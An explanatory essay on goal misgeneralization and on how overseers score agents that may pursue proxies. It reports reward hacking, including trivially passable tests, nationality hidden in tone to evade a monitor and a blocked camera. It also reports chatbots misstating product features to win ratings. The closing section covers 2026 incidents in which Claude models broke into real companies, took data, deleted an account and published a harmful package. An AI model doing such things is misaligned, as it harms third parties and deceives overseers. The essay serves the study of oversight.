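They call training *ambiguous* between *U* and *Ũ* if the same policies are optimal for both throughout *S*. If the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level, training is ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the end. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if training is ambiguous, *U* and *Ũ* diverge enough outside *S*, and the method might produce any agent that is optimal in *S*. The proof does not show how likely this is. Actual training methods favour some solutions over others, and Langosco and colleagues expect them to favour proxies that are simpler to learn or that come with more frequent rewards.

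Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a narrow criticism of the two older definitions. Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward, and Shah and colleagues set no formal standard for bad performance. "Very badly" in the newer definition seems open to the same criticism. Marklund and colleagues propose comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that comparison, running past the coin does no harm, because nobody would have collected the coin without the program either. Following the bad partner is worse than doing nothing, because it earns penalties.

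A mistaken coin-seeker that runs to the end acts optimally for reaching the end and very badly for reaching the coin, so it meets Friedl and colleagues' definition of an agent that misgeneralizes its goal, even though its goal is the intended one. The older definitions also count it, since they too consider only what the agent does or could quickly learn to do. That does not make the definitions bad, since designers who want to know whether a system is safe to use may not care whether it has the facts or the goal wrong. But an overseer who has established goal misgeneralization in any of these senses has not yet shown that the agent wanted the wrong thing.

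### Does such an agent act for a reason?

One might object that the CoinRun program neither wants nor believes anything, so there is no fact about which kind of mistake it makes. We can always give an explanatory reason for what it does, such as that moving right earned points in training. But it could act on an apparent reason only if something seemed to it to count in favour of moving right.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. As Friedl and colleagues explain, *representationalists* think it requires a suitable internal representation, while *dispositionalists* think it is a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways. Friedl and colleagues use "belief" for an agent's model of its environment, without claiming that the agent has a mind or is conscious. A high score on Langosco and colleagues' measure also does not show that a system has a belief or a goal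 inside it. The measure classified paths in their grid as the work of agents even though the researchers had generated those paths by a simple rule, such as taking the shortest route to a fixed square.

We have little reason to attribute beliefs to the CoinRun program. It had no memory in which to keep track of where the coin was in a particular level. Its goal is also unclear. The program had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how many points would follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, which suggests that the goal was to reach the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. But the actor kept moving right when it could pass through the wall, which suggests that the goal was to move right. It seems better to say that training gave the program a tendency to move right than to choose between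 a false belief and a wrong goal.

Beliefs and goals are more useful for describing agents that can learn a fact in one context and use it in others. If an agent that learns where the coin is can also answer questions about it, avoid it when asked to and plan a route past it, then "it knows where the coin is" explains much of its behavior. It then makes sense to ask whether the agent lacks the fact or doesn't care about it. On a dispositional view, these abilities may be enough for the agent to act on an apparent reason, while a representationalist would want to know what goes on inside it. The information test is therefore useful even before the overseer asks about goals, because an agent that no information can affect can hardly be said to have made a mistake.

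### What a language model writes about its reasons

Language models meet this condition better than the CoinRun program does, because one can tell them things in words. But it can be harder to tell whether they have a false belief or a wrong goal, because when a system's job is to follow instructions, pursuing the wrong task can look exactly like misunderstanding the request. Shah and colleagues gave a model called Gopher ten examples of working out sums such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. The instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. When asked for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The researchers conclude that it had learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering. It could also have had the goal of doing what the user wanted, but a false belief about what that was.

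Such a system may also have learned exactly what its trainers rewarded. InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But they add that its trainers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. If the raters would have preferred the advice to a refusal, the model made no mistake about the facts, and its goal was one that its training had rewarded.

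Friedl and colleagues' main result gives grounds for caution about settling such cases by asking the model why it acted, or by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They call an answer *honest* if it reports what the agent thinks most likely, and *truthful* if it is correct. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer will think. The two policies get the same marks as long as the engineer makes no mistakes, but they differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

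Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfect marking during training cannot guarantee an honest model if the marker would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents. If the marker makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, then under their assumptions every fully capable model will learn to tell the marker what the marker thinks.

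Their proofs concern questions about the environment, but the argument seems to extend to questions about reasons. An overseer can't directly observe why a model acted, so she can reward only explanations that seem right to her. A model trained this way might learn to describe its actual reasons or to write whatever she finds convincing. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that seeks the end of the level might say it thought the coin was there, because overseers forgive honest mistakes. Written reasoning that nobody has rewarded for sounding good is under less of this pressure, but it may still omit things that affected the answer.

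An explanation is still useful if the overseer treats it as a claim to test. If a model writes that it booked the restaurant because it thought Alice wanted to eat out, the overseer can tell it that Alice wants a video call and see what it books, preferably when it has no reason to suspect a test. She can also change only the facts that its reasoning cites. If the model makes the same choice whether or not the stated reason holds, that reason probably didn't lead to the choice. Shah and colleagues also hope that *interpretability* research, which studies the computations inside a model, will help developers select systems that give good answers for good reasons. They warn that this selection could also produce systems that deceive the interpretability tools.

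## How should an overseer score an agent that may be pursuing a proxy?

An overseer who trains an agent has to score it before she knows whether its mistakes come from false beliefs or from a wrong goal. Suppose an AI system that advises a hospital on medication recommends the usual drug for an infection, and the patient reacts badly to it because of an allergy mentioned only in an old letter in her file. The overseer could score the outcome, which was bad. She could score the reasoning steps behind the recommendation, each of which may look sound. Or she could score the choice given what the system could have known, in which case the score depends on whether it could have read the letter.

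Scoring outcomes rewards luck, since a careless system gets full marks whenever its patients happen to have no allergies. Luck evens out over many cases if the overseer records how good or bad each outcome was. But outcome scores also reward anything that makes a result look better than it is, and adding more cases does not fix that. Scoring steps rewards reasoning that convinces the overseer, even if something else led to the decision, and it penalizes good steps that she does not understand. Scoring the choice by the agent's information comes closest to judging its rationality, but if the overseer counts only what the system has read, the system can score higher by leaving old letters unopened. She therefore also has to score its decision about whether to look.

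An agent pursuing a proxy can get full marks on all three. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that aimed only to reach the end of the level would have gotten full marks while the coin was always there.

### Outcomes and steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares the first two kinds of score on school arithmetic. It distinguishes errors in a model's final answer from errors in its *trace*, the written steps that lead to the answer. A model can make two mistakes that cancel out and still get the right answer. Feedback on outcomes reduced wrong answers with few human labels, but reducing errors in the trace required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. The paper's general advice is to score outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to score the process otherwise.

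This is sensible for arithmetic, where anyone who checks a wrong step can see that it is wrong. More recent experiments show that scoring each step may not be enough if the agent also earns rewards for where its steps lead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps, because an early step prepares the ground for a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such preparation, since it favours actions that lead to high rewards later. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", removes the later rewards and puts the overseer's judgement in their place:

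- Ordinary training maximizes the reward for this step plus the expected rewards for all later steps.
- MONA maximizes the reward for this step plus the overseer's approval of it.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an agent's step will be, and she gives it without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to her.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same scores for each step. In one setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program and was scored on how many of its own tests the program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write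 correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, for example because they all had the same right answer. It scored well in training, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on the held-back tests.

In another setting, the model decided on loan applications. It first rewrote each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way made better decisions than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize, because the model had learned to convey nationality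 through its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion.

To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model then did much worse, while the MONA model did as well as before. An overseer who had only read the rewritten applications would have approved of both models. The difference appeared when the researchers varied nationality, which the written reasoning left out.

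The third setting was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so it could push both in, but the MONA agent did not.

These comparisons are clean because the two methods used the same scores. But the researchers designed each setting to contain a hack, and the two settings with language models had only two steps. The results show that an agent can get good marks for every step while following a bad strategy, but not how often this happens in practice.

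The benefit also disappears if approval depends on what the agent's action leads to. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed the rewritten application to a fixed decision-making model and used the result as the approval score. The hack returned because the agent learned to hint at nationality in a way that influenced the fixed model.

MONA has two limits that affect its fairness. It does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer, or a reply that flatters the user. The overseer also judges the agent's choice by the overseer's evidence instead of the agent's. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and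 colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA would act optimally if the approval were ideal, so any loss comes from the limits of the overseer's foresight. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour developers could still detect by other means.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Flattery is a problem for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the most common way of training chatbots, in which people rate or compare a model's replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that people usually give these ratings immediately. A customer who rates shopping advice before the product arrives is rating how well she expects the purchase to turn out. The chatbot influences that expectation, so it can get better ratings by raising her hopes.

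Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, delays the rating. It works as follows:

1. The chatbot advises a customer, who may be a person or another model playing one.
2. The customer decides whether to buy something and what to buy.
3. A model of the world simulates the result, such as whether the television she bought has the resolution she needed.
4. The customer or a separate evaluator rates the advice in the light of that result, and training uses this rating.

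Simulating the result avoids exposing people to real losses. It also makes it harder for the chatbot to influence the rating, because the model that simulates the facts doesn't need to be given the conversation.

Liang and colleagues tried this with shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In the shopping experiments, only the chatbot could see a table of three products' features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, her score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by what she paid. A larger language model played the customers during training. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose almost to the maximum while the customers' average score fell to −0.71. When the ratings followed simulated results instead, the average score was 0.18. It was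 still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the results.

The researchers also tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B by having 200 people look for assigned products in ten scenarios. Half the participants used each chatbot.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
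| Average score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In one example from the experiments, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. The chatbot trained with simulated results said that none of the products had it. The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so an overseer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

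Outcome bias makes people condemn a surgeon whose patient was unlucky, even though the surgeon could not have known that this patient would die. Using outcomes to score the chatbot is different, because the chatbot could usually see whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. When she discovered that it did not, the bad result was therefore evidence of bad advice.

Sometimes the table did not specify a feature, so the chatbot could not know whether the product would suit the customer. A single result may then reflect good or bad luck. The method therefore targets the average over many simulated results. If the simulated odds are accurate, good advice loses points when luck is bad but more than recovers them on other occasions.

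Averaging works less well if training records only which of two pieces of advice turned out better. Suppose one piece of advice always scores 0.9, while another scores 1 four times in five and −1 otherwise. The risky advice averages only 0.6 but wins 80 per cent of the comparisons. An overseer who counted wins would prefer it, just as one who counted errors would prefer the gambler in the mine. Liang and colleagues trained on comparisons. Their theory assumes that evaluators choose less consistently when two results are close. If so, the choices would reveal something about the size of the difference, but that assumption may not hold.

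Farquhar and colleagues object more generally to feedback that depends on consequences, because it can bring back multi-step hacks. Their variant of the loan experiment supports this objection, but there the agent's tone affected the decision on which its approval depended. In the shopping experiments, the chatbot cannot change a television's resolution, though it can affect which product the customer buys and so which facts she discovers. Hindsight therefore seems safest when it reveals facts that the agent could not have changed, and approval in advance seems safer when the agent can interfere with the evidence of its success.

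### Seeking out the cases where a proxy fails

Neither method helps much if the intended objective and the proxy lead to the same behaviour in nearly every case the overseer scores. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing the cases differently. One of their programs controls a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The intended objective is to find the cheese, and the proxy is to go to the corner.

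A policy's *regret* in a level is the highest expected reward that any policy could earn there minus the expected reward that this policy earns. Suppose that reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of the training levels.

| | Cheese in the corner (99% of levels) | Cheese elsewhere (1% of levels) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for going to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
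| Reward for going to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Regret of going to the corner | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training selects for high average reward, and a mouse that ignores cheese falls short by only one hundredth. Since training never finds a perfect policy, it may stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can pass as successfully trained.

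*Minimax regret* training targets the worst cases instead of the average. An automatic adversary searches for levels in which the mouse's regret is high, and the mouse then practises on those levels. While the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere. Pursuing the proxy then earns almost no reward. Under ideal conditions, a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small amount of the lowest possible also earns within that amount of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels, including those it meets after training.

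The adversary looks for high regret rather than just low reward because on some levels every policy does badly. If a wall cuts the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero reward and has zero regret. An adversary that looked for low reward could fill training with such mazes, from which the mouse would learn nothing about its goal.

In practice, the adversary has to estimate regret. One version stores levels on which the mouse has done badly and replays them. A more advanced version, called ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make new ones. The researchers estimated the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the mouse had earned there or, in a more idealized test, calculated it exactly.

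In the game with cheese in the corner, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. Every version of the regret method produced mice that went to the cheese when only 1 per cent of the levels had it elsewhere. With exact calculations of regret, ACCEL worked in all three games tested, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the proxy.

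The method failed when levels that separated the two goals were so rare that the adversary hardly ever came across one. In the main experiments, its edits could not create such levels. When edits could create them, ACCEL sometimes succeeded even though the original set contained none.

It also failed when the estimates of regret were poor. In a game called Keys and Chests, the mouse uses keys to open chests, and only the chests matter. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so picking up every key was sensible. The levels that distinguished collecting keys from opening chests had ten keys and three chests, so collecting every key wasted time. But the mouse seldom did well in those levels by chance, so its best past result was a poor estimate of what was possible. When ACCEL relied on that estimate, it did worse than ordinary training.

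Even ideal training of this kind requires designers who can create levels that separate the goals and score those levels correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases. An overseer who had never thought about where the cheese could be might have written a reward for reaching the corner, and searching for high regret would then reinforce her mistake.

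Regret can also include losses that the agent could not have avoided. The main proof assumes that the policy can see everything about the level. If it cannot, even the best policy may have some regret, just as the careful rescuers always saved one person fewer than was possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore adjust their guarantee for agents that see only part of the level.

An overseer cannot tell from the mouse's regret whether the mouse was indifferent to cheese or could recognize it only in the corner. Training on the same levels might fix either problem.

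### When the overseer knows less than the agent

All these methods go wrong if the overseer misunderstands what she is scoring. Suppose she judges a kitchen-tidying robot from a photograph of the counter, which looks the same whether the robot washes the dishes or hides them dirty in a cupboard. She is 90 per cent confident that an empty counter means clean dishes. She values clean dishes at 10 and hidden ones at 0, so she gives the empty counter a score of 9. If a training program applies that score to whatever the robot did, hiding the dishes also earns 9. If hiding them is quicker, the robot will learn to hide them. Liang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that feedback from people who cannot fully observe an AI system's actions can teach it to deceive them.

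One response is to model what the overseer believes, the approach named in the title of *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). In the kitchen, the program could treat her score as an average over what she thinks may have happened:

score = (her probability that the robot washed the dishes × the value to her of washed dishes) + (her probability that it hid them × the value to her of hidden dishes)

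The score of 9 fits values of 10 for washed dishes and 0 for hidden ones, but it also fits 9 for both. Suppose another photograph shows the cupboard door ajar, so she is only 50 per cent confident that the robot washed the dishes, and she gives it 5. Only values of 10 and 0 fit both scores, so the program can infer that she does not want hidden dishes, even though she has never caught the robot hiding any.

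For this inference to work, the program must know how confident the overseer was each time. If it wrongly thinks the first photograph made her certain, it will calculate values of 9 and 1. Her scores must also reflect what she values in the same way each time, and her beliefs must vary enough for the scores to separate one value from another. Finally, she must have considered the relevant possibility. If it has never occurred to her that the robot sometimes throws the dishes away, her scores will contain no information about how bad she thinks that is.

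The training program need not rely only on assumptions about the overseer's beliefs. Before scoring the robot, she can record what she thinks it did, which gives the program some evidence about her beliefs that doesn't come from the score. She might still describe her beliefs badly, and no model of them can supply facts that would change her values.

### When should the agent give way?

If the agent knows more than the overseer, it may be right when she rejects its reasons. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) describes an agent that examines a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but does not identify any error. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its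 conclusion. Philosophers call this state *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

A designer could prevent this with a *veto*, a rule that makes the agent give up any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. The best argument for the veto holds even if the critic is sometimes wrong. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that each received a warning, of which 900 are ill-founded and 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores 1, keeping an ill-founded one scores −1, and giving up a conclusion scores 0. An agent that cannot tell which warnings are misleading will score 0 if it always defers and −800 if it keeps every conclusion, so it should defer, even though it will give up 100 well-founded conclusions.

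Some agents may be able to do better. Suppose an internal signal is present in 95 per cent of well-founded cases and 5 per cent of ill-founded ones, but the agent cannot access it when assessing itself.

| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
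| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |

The agent does better by following the signal than by deferring if

chance of the signal in a well-founded case ÷ chance of the signal in an ill-founded case > (number of ill-founded cases × cost of keeping one) ÷ (number of well-founded cases × value of keeping one)

Here the right-hand side is 9, and the signal is 19 times as likely in a well-founded case, so the condition holds.

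Agolli shows that the overall accuracy of an agent's self-assessment is not enough reason for the agent to defer to it. In an extended version of the example, the self-assessment has a further source of information and judges 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly. But a veto changes what the agent does only when the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them, so imposing the veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37.

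The criticism is still useful in those 101 cases, because 44 of the conclusions are ill-founded, compared with only 1 in 39 of the conclusions that the agent keeps and its self-assessment approves. Suppose the agent reports its conclusions to other investigators, with the same gains and losses, and can check each one first for 0.2 points. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points, while checking them all and reporting only the good ones would earn 36.8. Agolli concludes that a rejected conclusion deserves scrutiny, but that a critic should be able to force its withdrawal only if there is evidence that this makes the agent better at telling good reasoning from bad.

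Confidence alone does not satisfy this condition. Suppose an agent feels confident in 95 per cent of the well-founded cases but also in 20 per cent of the ill-founded ones. If it trusted that feeling, it would keep 95 good conclusions and 180 bad ones, for a score of −85. Even with Agolli's original signal, the agent should defer if a bad conclusion does three times as much harm as a good one does good, because following the signal would then score −40. So a confident agent should defer unless someone has established how often its confidence accompanies bad reasoning after a warning. The agent cannot establish this by counting its disputed conclusions as correct.

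No one has shown that a current AI system meets the condition. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained a simple classifier to detect a language model's errors from its internal states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 in one test, while the model's own assessment of its answers scored 0.74. This suggests that a model can contain information about its errors that its self-assessment doesn't reflect. But as Agolli points out, the finding is about whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them is sound. It also doesn't show that such a signal guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning.

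Even an agent that meets the condition has a further reason to defer in action, because Agolli's scores measure how well an agent reasons, not whether it has the right goal. An agent whose only goal is to reach the end of a CoinRun level can reason perfectly about how to get there. If the overseer objects to that goal, the agent's good record in reasoning does not address her objection. And if she cannot tell a sound conclusion from a sound plan for reaching the wrong goal, she needs to be able to stop the agent while she finds out. The agent can wait without giving up its belief. Agolli likewise allows a warning to have more authority over an agent's actions than over its beliefs, for example by making it postpone an irreversible action.

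### Working out what went wrong

The overseer of the hospital system could use any of these methods after the patient's allergic reaction, and each would give her a different kind of evidence about the error.

| Method | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the outcome | The patient did badly | Whether the cause was bad luck, a false belief, poor reasoning or a wrong goal |
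| Approve each step | A false premise or bad inference that the overseer can recognize | Whether something the system did not mention, such as the drug's price, decided the matter |
| Rate the advice after simulated results | The advice raised false hopes | Whether the system knew better |
| Compare regret across patients | The system does badly mainly when the safer drug is expensive | Whether it is trying to save money or falsely believes that cheap drugs are safer |
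| Model the overseer's beliefs | What her earlier scores reveal about her values | Why the system made its recommendation |
| Check the conclusions its critics reject | How often it reasons well in those cases | Whether it reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal |

To tell a false belief from a wrong goal, the overseer could run an information test by showing the system the letter about the allergy. She could also change only the drug's price, as the researchers changed only the nationality on the loan applications. If the recommendation changes with the price, the price is influencing the system, whatever reasons it gives in writing.

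Farquhar and colleagues compare training an agent against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which can leave resistant bacteria alive. If the overseer used every test result to train the agent, it could learn to ignore the price only in the kinds of cases she checks. She should therefore keep some tests whose results never affect its training.

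## What do the 2026 incidents show about judging agents with false beliefs?

In 2026, AI developers had to work out whether their systems had done harm because of a false belief, poor reasoning or a wrong goal. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the computer systems of three real organizations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false. This excuses some of what the models did, but not all of it.

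### What the models did

The tests in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure a model's hacking ability, so it switches off safeguards that the released versions have. An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models had internet access. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model entered a real organization's systems.

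Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. After failing to get the flag from its intended target, it found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognized that the company was real but continued. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. It wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded again that everything was simulated, partly because the systems' date was in 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one gave the model a way into a security company's database.

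The remaining model, an unreleased research model, went looking for its assigned target on the internet after the target shut down partway through the test. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into a real company's system. It later recognized the company's name, concluded that the company was outside the exercise, and stopped.

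Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it kept looking for the flag, entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. An assessor who considered only the break-in would overlook the eight attempts to quit.

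### What the false instruction explains

At first, the instruction gave the models good reason to believe that whatever they found was part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic added that designers of such tests often include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance is not clear evidence that it is real.

Training may have given the models another reason to believe they were in a simulation. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. This resembles the coin that was always at the end of the level. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was fake. The model was right about that, so those episodes would not have shown it the danger of making the assumption.

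But evidence the agent finds later can outweigh an instruction. Suppose a model begins with a 0.1 per cent chance that the instruction is wrong, and then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the instruction is wrong rise from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, or about 1 per cent. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 9 per cent, and a third to about 50 per cent. The signs may not be independent, since a designer who copies one feature of the internet will probably copy others. In that case, the probability should rise more slowly.

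To test whether Mythos 5 had read its evidence fairly, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the run without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1 per cent of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and did not address whether it was real in the rest. The research model did better. It took 31 per cent of its evidence as a sign of reality while deliberating, compared with 66 per cent when copies judged the same evidence piece by piece.

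This comparison partly guards against hindsight bias, because the copies did not know how the run had ended. But they saw the outputs without the preceding context, which presumably included the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was legitimate evidence for a simulation, so even a perfect reasoner would have judged more of the outputs to be simulated during the run than when shown the outputs alone. Giving the copies the instruction along with each output would have been fairer.

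Other results are harder to explain in this way. Anthropic paused the record of the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged this in about 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure was about 15 per cent, although the model had gained no good evidence that it was in a simulation. It also admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when Anthropic described the answer as a private note and in 13 per cent otherwise, even though who would read the answer had no bearing on whether the internet was real.

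Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, one of these tools indicated that the model was representing it as real. The tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". One of its automated monitors also relied too much on a model's stated beliefs. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could also read the model's reasoning, which persuaded it that nothing was real, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

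### Changing what the models knew

Anthropic also ran a form of the information test. It chose points in the records, edited what the models had just seen, restarted them from there, and counted how often they carried on. The results for Opus 4.7 depended on which fact it received.

| What Anthropic added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
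| A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A firmer note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made little difference because the model already believed this. It said so in 89 per cent of its answers to direct questions. In 75 per cent of its answers, it also said that it was authorized to enter the company's systems. It seems to have assumed that the company had made an arrangement with the organizers. Telling it that nobody had given permission changed its choice.

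This supports the view that Opus 4.7 had a false belief, but not that it had good grounds for it. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that the authorization did not cover them. It therefore had what it needed to find its mistake. Unprompted, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

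Mythos 5 responded differently. Anthropic reran the episode with signs that the internet was real, added just before the point where the model had committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. An overseer who looked only at these results might have concluded that the model didn't care whether it harmed anyone.

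But when Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the route it had planned, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model did respond to the relevant fact, unlike a program that runs to the end of the level wherever the coin is. But it seems to have needed near certainty that its target was real before it changed its behaviour, whereas a considerate agent would have stopped if there was a serious possibility that the target was real.

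Another explanation is that the model continued largely because it had already started. Anthropic tested this by reminding it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A model that loses track of an instruction so quickly may not be weighing risks at all. Anthropic acknowledges that starting the reruns partway through a run that was already going wrong may itself have encouraged the model to continue.

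The research model's decision to stop looks like the best conduct in any of the incidents, but an assessor who saw only the original run would give the model too much credit for a lucky outcome. When Anthropic restarted it from the same point, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred, but it might have gone on indefinitely if its decisions were closely linked. Anthropic doesn't know which is true.

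Even so, the model's choice depended on what it believed. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real. Its instructions had also given it no option to abandon the task. When Anthropic let it do so without penalty if the environment had failed, it abandoned the task in every rerun, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

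### How sure must an agent be before it goes on?

A model can be fairly confident that it is in a simulation and still be wrong to continue, because the harm it would do if it were mistaken may be much greater than the benefit if it were right. Suppose that continuing is worth 1 if the situation is simulated and does harm of 1,000 if it is real, while stopping is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the situation is real, then:

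expected value of continuing = (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000

This is positive only if *p* is less than 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

| Probability that the situation is real | Expected value of continuing |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | +0.5 |
| 0.1% | About 0 |
| 1% | −9 |
| 5% | −49 |
| 25% | −249 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but the models' own answers suggest they were well over the limit. In one replay of the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic asked the model for the probability that the target was real infrastructure belonging to somebody else, and it answered 5 per cent. When asked why it was going ahead, it dismissed this figure as a careless hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most. That would still be at least several times over the limit, unless the true figure was far below the top of that range. The model added that its next step, registering an account, was not harmful in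 itself. That may be true, but it was registering the account to publish the package.

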